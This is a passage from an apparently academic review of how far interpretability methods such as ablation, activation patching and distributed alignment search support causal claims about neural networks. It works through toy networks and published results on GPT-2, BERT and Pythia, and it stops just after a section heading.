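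The rate also depends on the scoring rules. The models scored a cautious phrase such as "may encode" as if the author had written "encodes". "The circuit" counted as a claim that the circuit was unique, although authors often mean only the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%. Their scoring rules put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist in the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as a claim that needs only evidence of association.

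Joshi and colleagues state that the audit measures how a reader could interpret a paper's wording, not what the authors meant or whether the findings are true. One of the papers they used to calibrate the scoring had gaps of up to two levels, yet several groups had replicated its results. The audit also has no score for the range of inputs. Joshi and colleagues list generalising from a single set of inputs as a common pattern, but do not count the papers that do it. The 53.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often researchers extrapolate without evidence.

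### Judging interpretability by its results

According to Joshi and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) instead proposes choosing proxy tasks on which success should help with an ultimate goal, and judging methods by how well they do on those tasks. A team that wants to catch models lying might collect conversations in which it knows the model lied, and use whichever method detects the most lies. It would not matter much whether the method found the model's real mechanism. This proposal is partly a response to scores such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, which reveal little about what the network has learned.

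Interpretability research can produce useful results without a complete causal account. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess-playing network, and the grandmasters improved. Others have made models refuse requests by adding a particular vector to their activations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge both successes.

They reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the proxy. Several explanations of a model's internals might do equally well on the team's conversations, but some might fail on the lies the team most wants to catch. For example, the detector might have learned to recognise the style of those conversations. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features fail under distribution shift. They think this happened because the training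 inputs did not determine which features should generalise, and they do not see it as a reason to abandon sparse autoencoders.

The reply is right that a good score on a proxy does not by itself justify trust elsewhere. But a pragmatist could accept this and use more varied proxies, including some deliberately unlike the training data. Joshi and colleagues agree that such extensive testing deals with part of the problem. In the toy network, both sides would recommend trying inputs above 10, the pragmatist because users might enter them, and Joshi and colleagues because inputs up to 10 cannot reveal what h2 does.

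Interpretability researchers disagree more about cases that nobody can test. For these cases, Joshi and colleagues offer a guarantee that depends on stated assumptions, for example that sentiment and topic vary separately in the data. They admit that someone still has to ask whether the assumptions hold when people use the model. A pragmatist also has to assume that the proxies resemble the real cases, but may never have written that assumption down.

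## Are ablation and activation patching interventions in Woodward's sense?

Joshi and colleagues place ablation and activation patching on the second level of their ladder, which covers interventions. By Woodward's definition, a change to a network is an intervention only if it meets conditions M1 to M4. Whether it meets them depends on which variable the researchers have in mind and what they claim about it. For example, for one of the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, let X be the head's activation at the last word of the prompt, Y the logit difference, I the code that overwrites the activation, and G the claim that the head attends to "Mary" and raises that name's score.

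### Four conditions, one attention head

M1 requires that I change X and that nothing else contribute to the change. Ablation and activation patching meet the second condition because the code replaces whatever the earlier layers computed with a new value, like the nail through the barometer dial. But they may not change X. The ablations of h2 in the earlier toy network only replaced 0 with 0, so by M1 they were not interventions on h2 and showed nothing about it.

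Under M2, G must predict that the change in X will change Y. Activation patching meets this requirement best. If researchers copy the head's activation from a prompt whose answer is "Anna", G predicts that Anna's score will rise and Mary's will fall, a result that is unlikely to happen by accident. G's prediction is vaguer for zero and mean ablation, because no name corresponds to a list of zeros or to an average over a hundred names. It predicts only that Mary's lead will shrink, and almost any damage to the network could have that result. Resampled ablation takes the value from another input, often a random one, so G makes a specific prediction for each run. That detail is lost if researchers report only the average fall in the logit difference.

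M3 requires that I affect Y only through X. When X is the head's whole activation, all four methods satisfy M3, since the code changes nothing else and later components respond only because X changed. M3 can fail when X is something the activation is supposed to represent, such as which landmark a sentence mentions. Copying an activation from the Louvre sentence into the Colosseum sentence also copies any other information the head carries that differs between the two, perhaps that the Louvre is a museum, and this could change the output by itself. Zero ablation is worse because it also removes the information that the prompts share, which mean and resampled ablation preserve, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

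Testing a claim about a particular route requires a narrower change. Suppose that in G an S-Inhibition Head affects the answer through the Name Mover Heads. If researchers overwrite the head's output, every later component receives the new value, so the change can reach the answer by other routes and M3 fails for this claim. Miller and colleagues describe edge patching, which changes only what one later component receives from the head. Researchers can also separate every path from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

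M4 rules out a correlation between I and the other causes of Y. Woodward notes that the same patient cannot both receive a drug and go without it, so a trial has to compare groups. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the change, and every activation computed before the change is identical in both runs. M4 can fail only if the researcher compares runs on different prompts, for example by ablating the head on long prompts and using short prompts as the baseline.

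So the four methods usually qualify as interventions on activations, but it is much less clear that they qualify as interventions on what the activations represent. Woodward's conditions also do not require the new value of X to be one that X ever takes without intervention.

### A patch that works through a silent unit

Many researchers think that networks store information in directions, meaning weighted combinations of units. They therefore patch the amount of activation along one direction and leave the rest of the activation as it was. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this goes wrong. It takes in a number x and has three hidden units:

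a = x

b = 0

c = x

y = 0·a + 2·b + 1·c

The output always equals the input, x. Unit c carries x to the output. Unit a also holds x, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. Changing unit b would strongly affect the output, but b is 0 for every input.

An input of 1 gives hidden values (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Suppose we patch from the run with input 3 into the run with input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The component along this direction depends on a + b, which is 1 for input 1 and 3 for input 3. The patch raises a + b to 3 and leaves c and a − b at 1, so the hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3.

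| Patched from the run with x = 3 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit c | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Units a and b completely | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch works by switching on b, which is inactive in normal use. Unit a supplies the difference between the two runs and b passes it to the output, although neither does anything useful alone. Anyone who saw only the outputs would wrongly conclude that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0), just as it does in c.

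Woodward's conditions allow this patch. Let s = a + b and d = a − b, so the output is y = s − d + c. Setting s to any value, on any input, makes the output equal that value. The rule y = s is therefore invariant under every intervention on s, for every input, whereas most laws are invariant under only some interventions. On Woodward's account, s is a cause of y. But this doesn't show that the network carries x to the output through s, because in an ordinary run s and d are equal and cancel out.

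Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. After the S-Inhibition Heads, they searched both the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the running total to which all components add their results. Then they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers the right name, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong one.

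| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the Name Mover Heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

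The MLP has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden directions have no effect on anything later, like unit a. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the part of it that lies in those directions. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part was removed. Makelov and colleagues also tested both directions on names, objects and sentence templates that they had not used in the search, and both passed this check, which researchers often rely on. The MLP patch therefore worked on new prompts even though the MLP apparently wasn't doing the job before the patch.

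They found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching a single direction could make the model complete a sentence about one landmark with the location of another, but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also showed that some well-known methods for editing a fact in a model's weights are nearly equivalent to such a patch. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

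### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the tiny network copies its input in two ways, as in x − x + x, and that the patch reveals one of them. They also argue that no way of dividing activations into directions is privileged, so a discovery about (1, 1, 0) is as real as one about c. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the tiny network, where a different choice of axes would exchange the roles of c and (1, 1, 0).

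Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot reach the output and checks whether the patch still works. They apply it to c, a direction both sides accept. Patching c from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 gives 5. The part of c's direction that reaches the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part alone gives only 1.8, so four fifths of the effect disappears.

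This calculation does not rescale the shortened direction, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5 again. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make things worse for c. Even with rescaling, the test fails, because (1, 1, 0) also passes. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and every candidate reduces to that direction. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps two fifths of its effect and c keeps one fifth. Either way, the test does not distinguish (1, 1, 0) from c in the network that Makelov and colleagues invented to explain the problem.

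It does distinguish the two directions in GPT-2, but Wu and colleagues object to the measurements there. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a single component that moves the logit difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The objection also doesn't explain the contrast in the table, where patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the logit difference but patching everything in the MLP, including that direction, slightly raised it.

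This contrast could mean that the MLP takes no part in the task, or that it contains two strong signals about name order that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first, simpler reading, partly because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction therefore shows very little about what the layer learned. They also expect one in every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and it would be odd if all of those MLPs were involved in the task. This seems the stronger argument, and it does not depend on the disputed test. Wu and colleagues are right, however, that the patch reveals something true about the network. The mistake is to infer that the network uses a direction because its output responds to that direction.

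### Activations that no input produces

No input to the tiny network gives the hidden values (2, 1, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such activations divergent and give a simple argument that patching will often create them. Suppose a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching individual units is sure to stay within the normal region only if every combination of the units' normal values also occurs normally, and units in real networks are rarely so independent.

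Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search. They used Llama-family language models, with 8 billion parameters for two of the methods and 7 billion for the third. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the normal ones than a comparison set of normal activations was. They stress that this does not make the methods' results wrong.

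In their view, some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies a change by zero, as the tiny network does with unit a, the change cannot affect the output. Or a later layer may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, so an unusual combination of values has no effect if the signs stay the same. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A change that leaves the final answer the same may still alter an intermediate step, which matters for any claim about that step.

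The harmful kind switches on what they call hidden pathways. In one of their examples, a small network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is above zero. Class B inputs activate none of the units. The experimenters try to turn B into A by adding the average difference between A and B activations. Judged by the output, this works for both B examples. In one, the sum rises to 0.25 through a unit that also responds to some real A inputs. In the other, it rises to 0.5 entirely through a unit that no A or B input activates.

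A hidden pathway may also stay unnoticed until something else changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that other parts of the network might supply. With the second patch, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, it never answers C when the context value is below 1. Testing the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would make it look reliable, and finding every such dependence would require testing every context.

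The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. The penalty grows as the patched activation moves away from normal activations on inputs that already have the properties the patch is meant to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced this distance without reducing the share of answers that changed as intended. In an artificial task with ten classes, the average distance was 0.032 with the ordinary method and 0.007 with the penalty alone, while accuracy was about the same (99.7% and 99.9%).

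The penalty made more difference when they trained the method on one cluster of classes and tested it on another with different spacing, where directions found with the penalty transferred better. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 in distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation. This is some of the most direct evidence that unnatural activations hurt extrapolation. But the task was artificial, and the runs also differed in their training objective, so something other than distance may explain part of the pattern.

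Staying close to normal activations isn't a guarantee either, as Grant and colleagues say. In their three-unit example, they repair the misleading patch by moving the activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, and the effect disappears. But that mixture is halfway between the two A examples, and the network computes a sum of 0 for it, so it doesn't count as an A, although both examples do. In the artificial task, the targets of their penalty are also averages of normal activations, which the network may never produce.

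### Scores that depend on the ablation

Interpretability researchers had already found in 2024 that the choice of ablation affects their results. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to change whole components, single connections or complete paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- at which words in the prompt to make the change;
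- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six methodological choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described the indirect object circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied such details, the circuit's faithfulness changed a great deal, and they report similar results for other circuits. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

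On Woodward's account, the same circuit can have different faithfulness scores under different ablations without contradiction. Mean ablation over three-name prompts preserves what those prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Under zero ablation, the same heads would have to work without that information. Each score measures how the circuit would perform under a particular change to the rest of the network, and the scores conflict only if someone reports them all as the circuit's faithfulness without specifying the ablation.

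Asiaee measured how large the difference can be in a network that reads handwritten digits. He simplified the network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether the simplified and full networks still agreed after he swapped some units' values with those from another image. The best simplified version agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of a swap, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

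His results for the indirect object task show how much the direction of the test matters. He copied the activations of three Name Mover Heads from normal runs into runs on corrupted prompts, and on average this recovered 96.4% of the normal score. Wang and colleagues ablated everything except their 26 heads and recovered 87%. The higher figure does not mean that three heads do the task better than 26, because the copied activations already contained the results of the earlier heads' work, so the test did not require the three heads to find the right name. The test also capped recovery on each prompt at 100%.

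### When other heads compensate

Larger models also have components that act like the Backup Name Mover Heads. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that later components that are normally inactive can hide the effect of patching and make an important component look unimportant.

Compensation might seem to violate M3, since the ablation changes other causes of the output. But Woodward makes an exception for causes that lie between X and Y, and the backup heads respond to the ablation only through what they receive from earlier layers. A simplified model makes the arithmetic clear. Let m be the contribution of a main head and b that of a backup head:

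b = max(0, 2 − m)

y = m + b

Normally m is 3, so b is 0 and y is 3. Ablating the main head sets m to 0, b rises to 2, and y falls only to 2, so the total effect is 1. If the experimenter also holds b at its normal value of 0, y falls to 0, so the direct effect is 3. The direct effect measures what the main head does in an ordinary run, while the total effect measures what would change without it. Woodward's later definition of a direct cause, which holds the other variables fixed, already distinguishes direct from total effects.

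Compensation also doesn't break modularity, the requirement that the rule for one part can change without changing the rules for others. Overwriting m doesn't change the rule for b. The summary "b contributes nothing" fails, but it only described the rule's result when m is at least 2. In a trained network the functions stay fixed during an ablation, so this holds however elaborate the compensation is. In practice, though, nobody has written down the backup heads' rule as a short formula. Until someone does, researchers have to measure compensation separately for each combination of heads, and a network with 144 heads has far too many combinations to measure.

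Compensation may be useful evidence about untested inputs. If an unfamiliar prompt reduced m to 1, the main head alone would produce an output of 1, but the backup would add 1, making the output 2. An experimenter could anticipate this after ablating the main head and seeing the backup respond, but not from ordinary runs alone, in which b is always 0.

### Do unnatural activations count as evidence?

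Some researchers regard an activation that no real input produces as irrelevant to how a network treats real inputs. Craver and colleagues' matching requirement fits this view. The opposing view is that each layer of a network is a function defined for any activation, so its output for a strange activation is as much a fact about the function as its output for a familiar one. Woodward would sympathise with this second view, because in his account an explanatory relationship has to describe correctly what would happen under a manipulation, even a hypothetical one.

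A strict ban on unnatural activations would also exclude some of the evidence needed for extrapolation. In the earlier toy network, for example, it would rule out setting h2 to 5 during a run on a tested input, and only experiments of that kind showed how h2 affects the output.

The permissive view has the opposite weakness. The experiment on h2 and the patch along (1, 1, 0) both switch on a silent unit and correctly measure its effect on the output. Some inputs activate h2, but none activate b. This difference determines which result matters, and neither experiment reveals it. In these small networks we can see it in the first layer, where h2 has a threshold of 10 and b has a weight of zero.

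A result from an unnatural activation is best read as a conditional claim that if an input ever produced this activation, the output would change in this way. In a large model, finding out whether any input does so requires a search. Makelov and colleagues partly did this for their direction in GPT-2's running total by checking how it behaved on ordinary web text as well as on the prompts about names. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence that could affect later layers and repeat each patch in several contexts. Neither precaution covers every input, but each can reveal a silent pathway that a good score on the original prompts would hide.

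## Do successful interventions single out one mechanism?

A patch can change the output exactly as one explanation predicts, but a rival explanation may predict the same change. The experiment then gives us no reason to trust one explanation over the other on untested inputs where their predictions differ. If their predictions match on every untested input, the choice between them hardly matters for extrapolation.

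Causal abstraction is a precise way to compare an explanation with a network. The explanation is a simple causal model, and it is an abstraction of the network if we can map its variables to parts of the network so that matching interventions have matching effects.

### Swapping one value between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea with a tiny network. It takes in two truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works out whether both are true:

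h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

O = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The network answers "true" if O is above zero. This happens only when both inputs are 1, which gives O = 0.08.

The simple model has two variables, V1 for the first truth value and V2 for the second, and it outputs "true" if both are true. A natural mapping pairs V1 with h1 and V2 with h2.

An interchange intervention tests this mapping with two inputs, a base and a source. We copy the value of V1 from the source into the base run of the simple model, and the value of h1 from the source into the base run of the network. This is activation patching applied to the explanation as well as the network. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the simple model, V1 becomes true and V2 is already true, so the answer should change to "true". But in the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so O is −0.26 and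 the answer is "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts. With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 swaps of h1. Only the one above is a mismatch, so the accuracy is 15/16, or about 94%.

The mapping was at fault here. Geiger and colleagues rotate the pair (h1, h2) by 20 degrees to get two new quantities:

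y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2

y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

Substituting the network's first two equations gives y1 = x1 and y2 = x2. Copying y1 from (1, 1) into (0, 1) and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, so O is 0.08 and the network outputs "true". All 16 swaps now match.

Strictly, causal abstraction requires a match for every input and every intervention on the mapped parts. The accuracy score covers only swaps between inputs that the researchers supply, so a score of 100% establishes invariance only under those swaps.

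### Learning the mapping

In a larger network nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions of it each variable of the simple model should occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, rotate the activations, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
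4. Compare the network's answers with the answers that the simple model gives after the same swaps.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Grant and colleagues describe an extra set of dimensions that holds any activity with no counterpart in the simple model. Researchers originally had to find the number of dimensions per variable by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the method that learns this number too.

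Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. They tested three simple models and compared the learned rotations with a search through groups of whole neurons. The table gives the best scores for the network's first layer. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the simple model computes on the way to its answer | Learned rotation | Search over neurons |
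|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% |
| Only a copy of the first object | 52% | 50% |

Two of the models do almost equally well, but they are compatible, since a network that checks both pairs also checks the first. A second experiment, by Geiger and colleagues, is more troubling. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". They found a perfect match for a model with a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But they could then split the dimensions matched to that variable into two parts, one for each word, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words and not the relation between them.

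Whether a layer stores the relation or only the two words matters for word pairs that BERT has not seen. If it stores the relation, BERT has already worked it out by that layer; otherwise the later layers still have to, and they may succeed for familiar pairs but fail for others. A perfect score for the entailment variable did not distinguish these possibilities. In both experiments, Geiger and colleagues also computed the scores on the same data they used to learn the rotation, and reported the best of three runs.

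### Several explanations for one network

The small network that checks two truth values has rival explanations too. One is that it adds its inputs and answers "true" if the sum is at least 2. This model has one variable, the sum, which we can map to h1 + h2. The network's output depends only on h1 + h2, so copying that value from a source always gives the source's answer, as the adding model predicts. The adding model scores 16 out of 16, the same as the model that checks each input separately.

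Both explanations are right about every input made of zeros and ones, and about every swap between such inputs. We can extend the first to other numbers by reading it as "both inputs are at least 1". The bottom three rows of the table show inputs outside the original set.

| x1, x2 | O | Network | Both at least 1 | Sum at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.80 | false | false | false |
| 0, 1 | −1.20 | false | false | false |
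| 1, 0 | −0.52 | false | false | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.08 | true | true | true |
| 0, 2 | −0.60 | false | false | true |
| 2, 0 | 0.76 | true | false | true |
| 1.5, 0 | 0.12 | true | false | false |

Both explanations fail on the last of the new inputs. The network gives its first input about twice as much weight as its second, but this doesn't affect the answer when each input is 0 or 1.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation by the field's own standards, a property called identifiability. They used small networks that compute logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation, and they tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit in the network that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. The second starts from a proposed algorithm and looks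 for places in the network that match it, using interchange intervention accuracy as the test.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with it in several places. Demanding perfect scores did not remove the ambiguity.

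A network can contain more than one circuit for the same behavior. Suppose two hidden units each compute whether both inputs are true, and the output takes the larger of the two values. Either unit alone is then a perfect circuit. A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation, because someone has to decide what a unit's values stand for. A unit that is 0 when both inputs are false and 1 otherwise computes "either is true" if 1 means yes, and "neither is true" if 0 means yes. This ambiguity in interpretation is harmless, because both readings lead to the same predictions. The ambiguity between circuits may not be, because the two units could respond differently to an input outside the original set.

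### What if the mapping can be anything?

So far the mappings have been linear, meaning that they only rotate or combine activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the mapping may be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, at least for swaps between inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

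- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on different inputs producing different activations. The mapping can therefore identify the input from the activation, compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, and put that value in a slot, with a record of the original input in the spare space. When an experimenter copies a different value into the slot, the result is usually a combination that no input produces. The mapping still has to turn this combination into an activation, but nothing determines which one, so the mapping can use one that leads to the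 answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network could be doing something else.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge that the second and third sometimes fail. They also tested whether such mappings can be found in practice, using a reversible neural network as the mapping. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear mappings did much worse at the network's third layer than at its first, which seems to show where the network stores its variables. This pattern disappeared with the non-linear mapping, which scored close to perfect at all three layers. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex mapping still scored over 80%.

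The next experiment used indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or the opposite order. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. With the non-linear mapping, randomly initialised models of every size reached an accuracy of 100%. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training. Linear mappings improved roughly as the model did.

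The theorem does not cover the random models, because they do not meet its fifth assumption. In this respect the experiments are more damaging than the proof, since a score that is as high before training as after it cannot be evidence of what the model learned.

The third simple model in the earlier table, which only copies the first object, still scored about 50% with the non-linear mapping, even though the theorem covers it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on only 1,000 examples and tested it on those same examples, it scored over 99%. With 1.28 million examples, it could not get above 55% even on its own training data. They think the mapping network was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes. So when an algorithm fails in practice, the failure may reflect the capacity of the mapping as much as the workings of the network.

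### Keeping the mapping simple

The most direct reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. Sutter and colleagues advise this where there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. But researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out how a network stores information, and this restriction makes them assume part of the answer. The assumption is also sometimes false, since other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. If we allow only simple mappings, we may miss a real mechanism, but if we allow complex ones, we may find a mechanism that isn't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the mappings should be.

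Even with linear mappings, the search can account for some of the score. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on random networks that were at chance on the pairs task. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because it then had a lot of random structure to choose from. Sutter and colleagues similarly found linear mappings that were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that the mappings had learned some of the task. Researchers can at least measure how much of the score comes from the search by repeating it on an untrained copy of the network.

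The restriction also would not rule out either of the two explanations of the small logical network, because both of their mappings are linear. The ambiguity between them comes from the inputs.

### Testing the mapping on new inputs

Another reply is to judge a mapping only on inputs outside its training data, where one that merely memorises should fail. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem does not guarantee that the mapping can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs, and they compare the mapping in the proof to extreme overfitting. But their learned mappings did work on held-out test examples, including in the random models, so an ordinary held-out test was not enough to expose the problem.

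In a stricter test, the mapping was learned on one set of names and tested on a completely different set, and its accuracy on the new names was low. It had apparently been fitted to particular names and had not found a place where the model records the order of names in general.

Passing the stricter test would be a reason to rely on a mapping for other new names, but a much weaker reason to rely on it for prompts in French. It would not show that the network normally uses the location the mapping identifies, since Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction also worked on new names.

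For the small logical network, a held-out test drawn from zeros and ones can't distinguish the two explanations, because both pass all 16 possible swaps for each variable. We have to try an input on which they disagree, such as (0, 2).

### Equivalent explanations

Perhaps we shouldn't look for a single explanation. Because Méloux and colleagues found a many-to-many relationship, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing interpretations by the whole family of networks that implement them. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation is a faithful abstraction of it, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

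When two inputs are each 0 or 1, "add the inputs and answer true if the sum is at least 2" is equivalent to "count the zeros and answer true if there are none". The number of zeros is always 2 minus the sum, so any part of a network that tracks one tracks the other. The explanation that checks each input separately is not equivalent to these, because a network whose only hidden unit equals x1 + x2 adds its inputs but has no hidden unit for either one alone.

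Sun and Toneva also give a way to test whether two networks have equivalent interpretations without writing down either interpretation. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's. If the variants of one network resemble it no more than the second network does, the two networks get a score near 1. If the networks are easy to tell apart, the score is near 0.

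Sun and Toneva first checked the method on a case with known answers, the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting ones. For indirect object identification, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which use different circuits according to earlier work. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they are not sure why.

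Sun and Toneva hope that researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. They found the 160-million-parameter Pythia model equivalent to the 2.8-billion-parameter one, for example. Extrapolating from one network to another would be useful, but it does not extend the explanation to new inputs. Sun and Toneva define a task as a set of inputs, and two interpretations are equivalent only relative to a task. For the pair (2, 0), the explanation that adds the numbers predicts "true" because the sum is 2, while the explanation that counts zeros, though equivalent on the task, predicts "false" because the pair contains a zero. The variants have the same limit, because a component outside the circuit may be irrelevant to 200 sentences about Mary and John but relevant to something else.

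### Multiple realizability

Philosophers call a function multiply realizable if different structures can carry it out, as mechanical and digital clocks both tell the time. This idea leads to an objection to using mechanisms to predict what networks do. If a network can produce the same behaviour through many different activations and routes, finding one of these on the tested inputs gives little reason to expect the same one on other inputs.

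Fixed weights limit the mechanisms one network can use, but the objection still applies to untested inputs. Equivalence classes only partly answer it. They let us ignore differences in weights or activations that leave the algorithm unchanged, but if the network switches to another algorithm on unfamiliar inputs, the explanation fails there even if the answers are still correct.

### Do we need a unique explanation?

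Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who wants an explanation for prediction and control may be content with several that all work. An engineer who will only give the small network zeros and ones can use either of its explanations, since both make the same predictions about every output and every swap.

This pragmatic view works for extrapolation only if the surviving explanations agree about the new input. When they disagree, researchers know which input to try next. Running the network on (0, 2) gives "false", which eliminates the adding explanation, and running it on (2, 0) then eliminates the other. Joshi and colleagues' question of whether the evidence can settle a claim is useful here because listing the surviving explanations shows which predictions are in doubt.

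Agreement between explanations is weaker evidence than disagreement. For the input (1.5, 0), both explanations predicted "false" but the network answered "true". Researchers can compare only the explanations somebody has proposed, and in a large model they cannot list all the others.

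## Do circuits found on some inputs hold on others?

Researchers can find out whether a circuit holds on new inputs by running it on them or by proving something about it in advance. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier attempts and found that few people had tested a circuit outside its original prompts, and that fewer still had looked at what its components did there. Their study began with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.

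### Adding a second Mary

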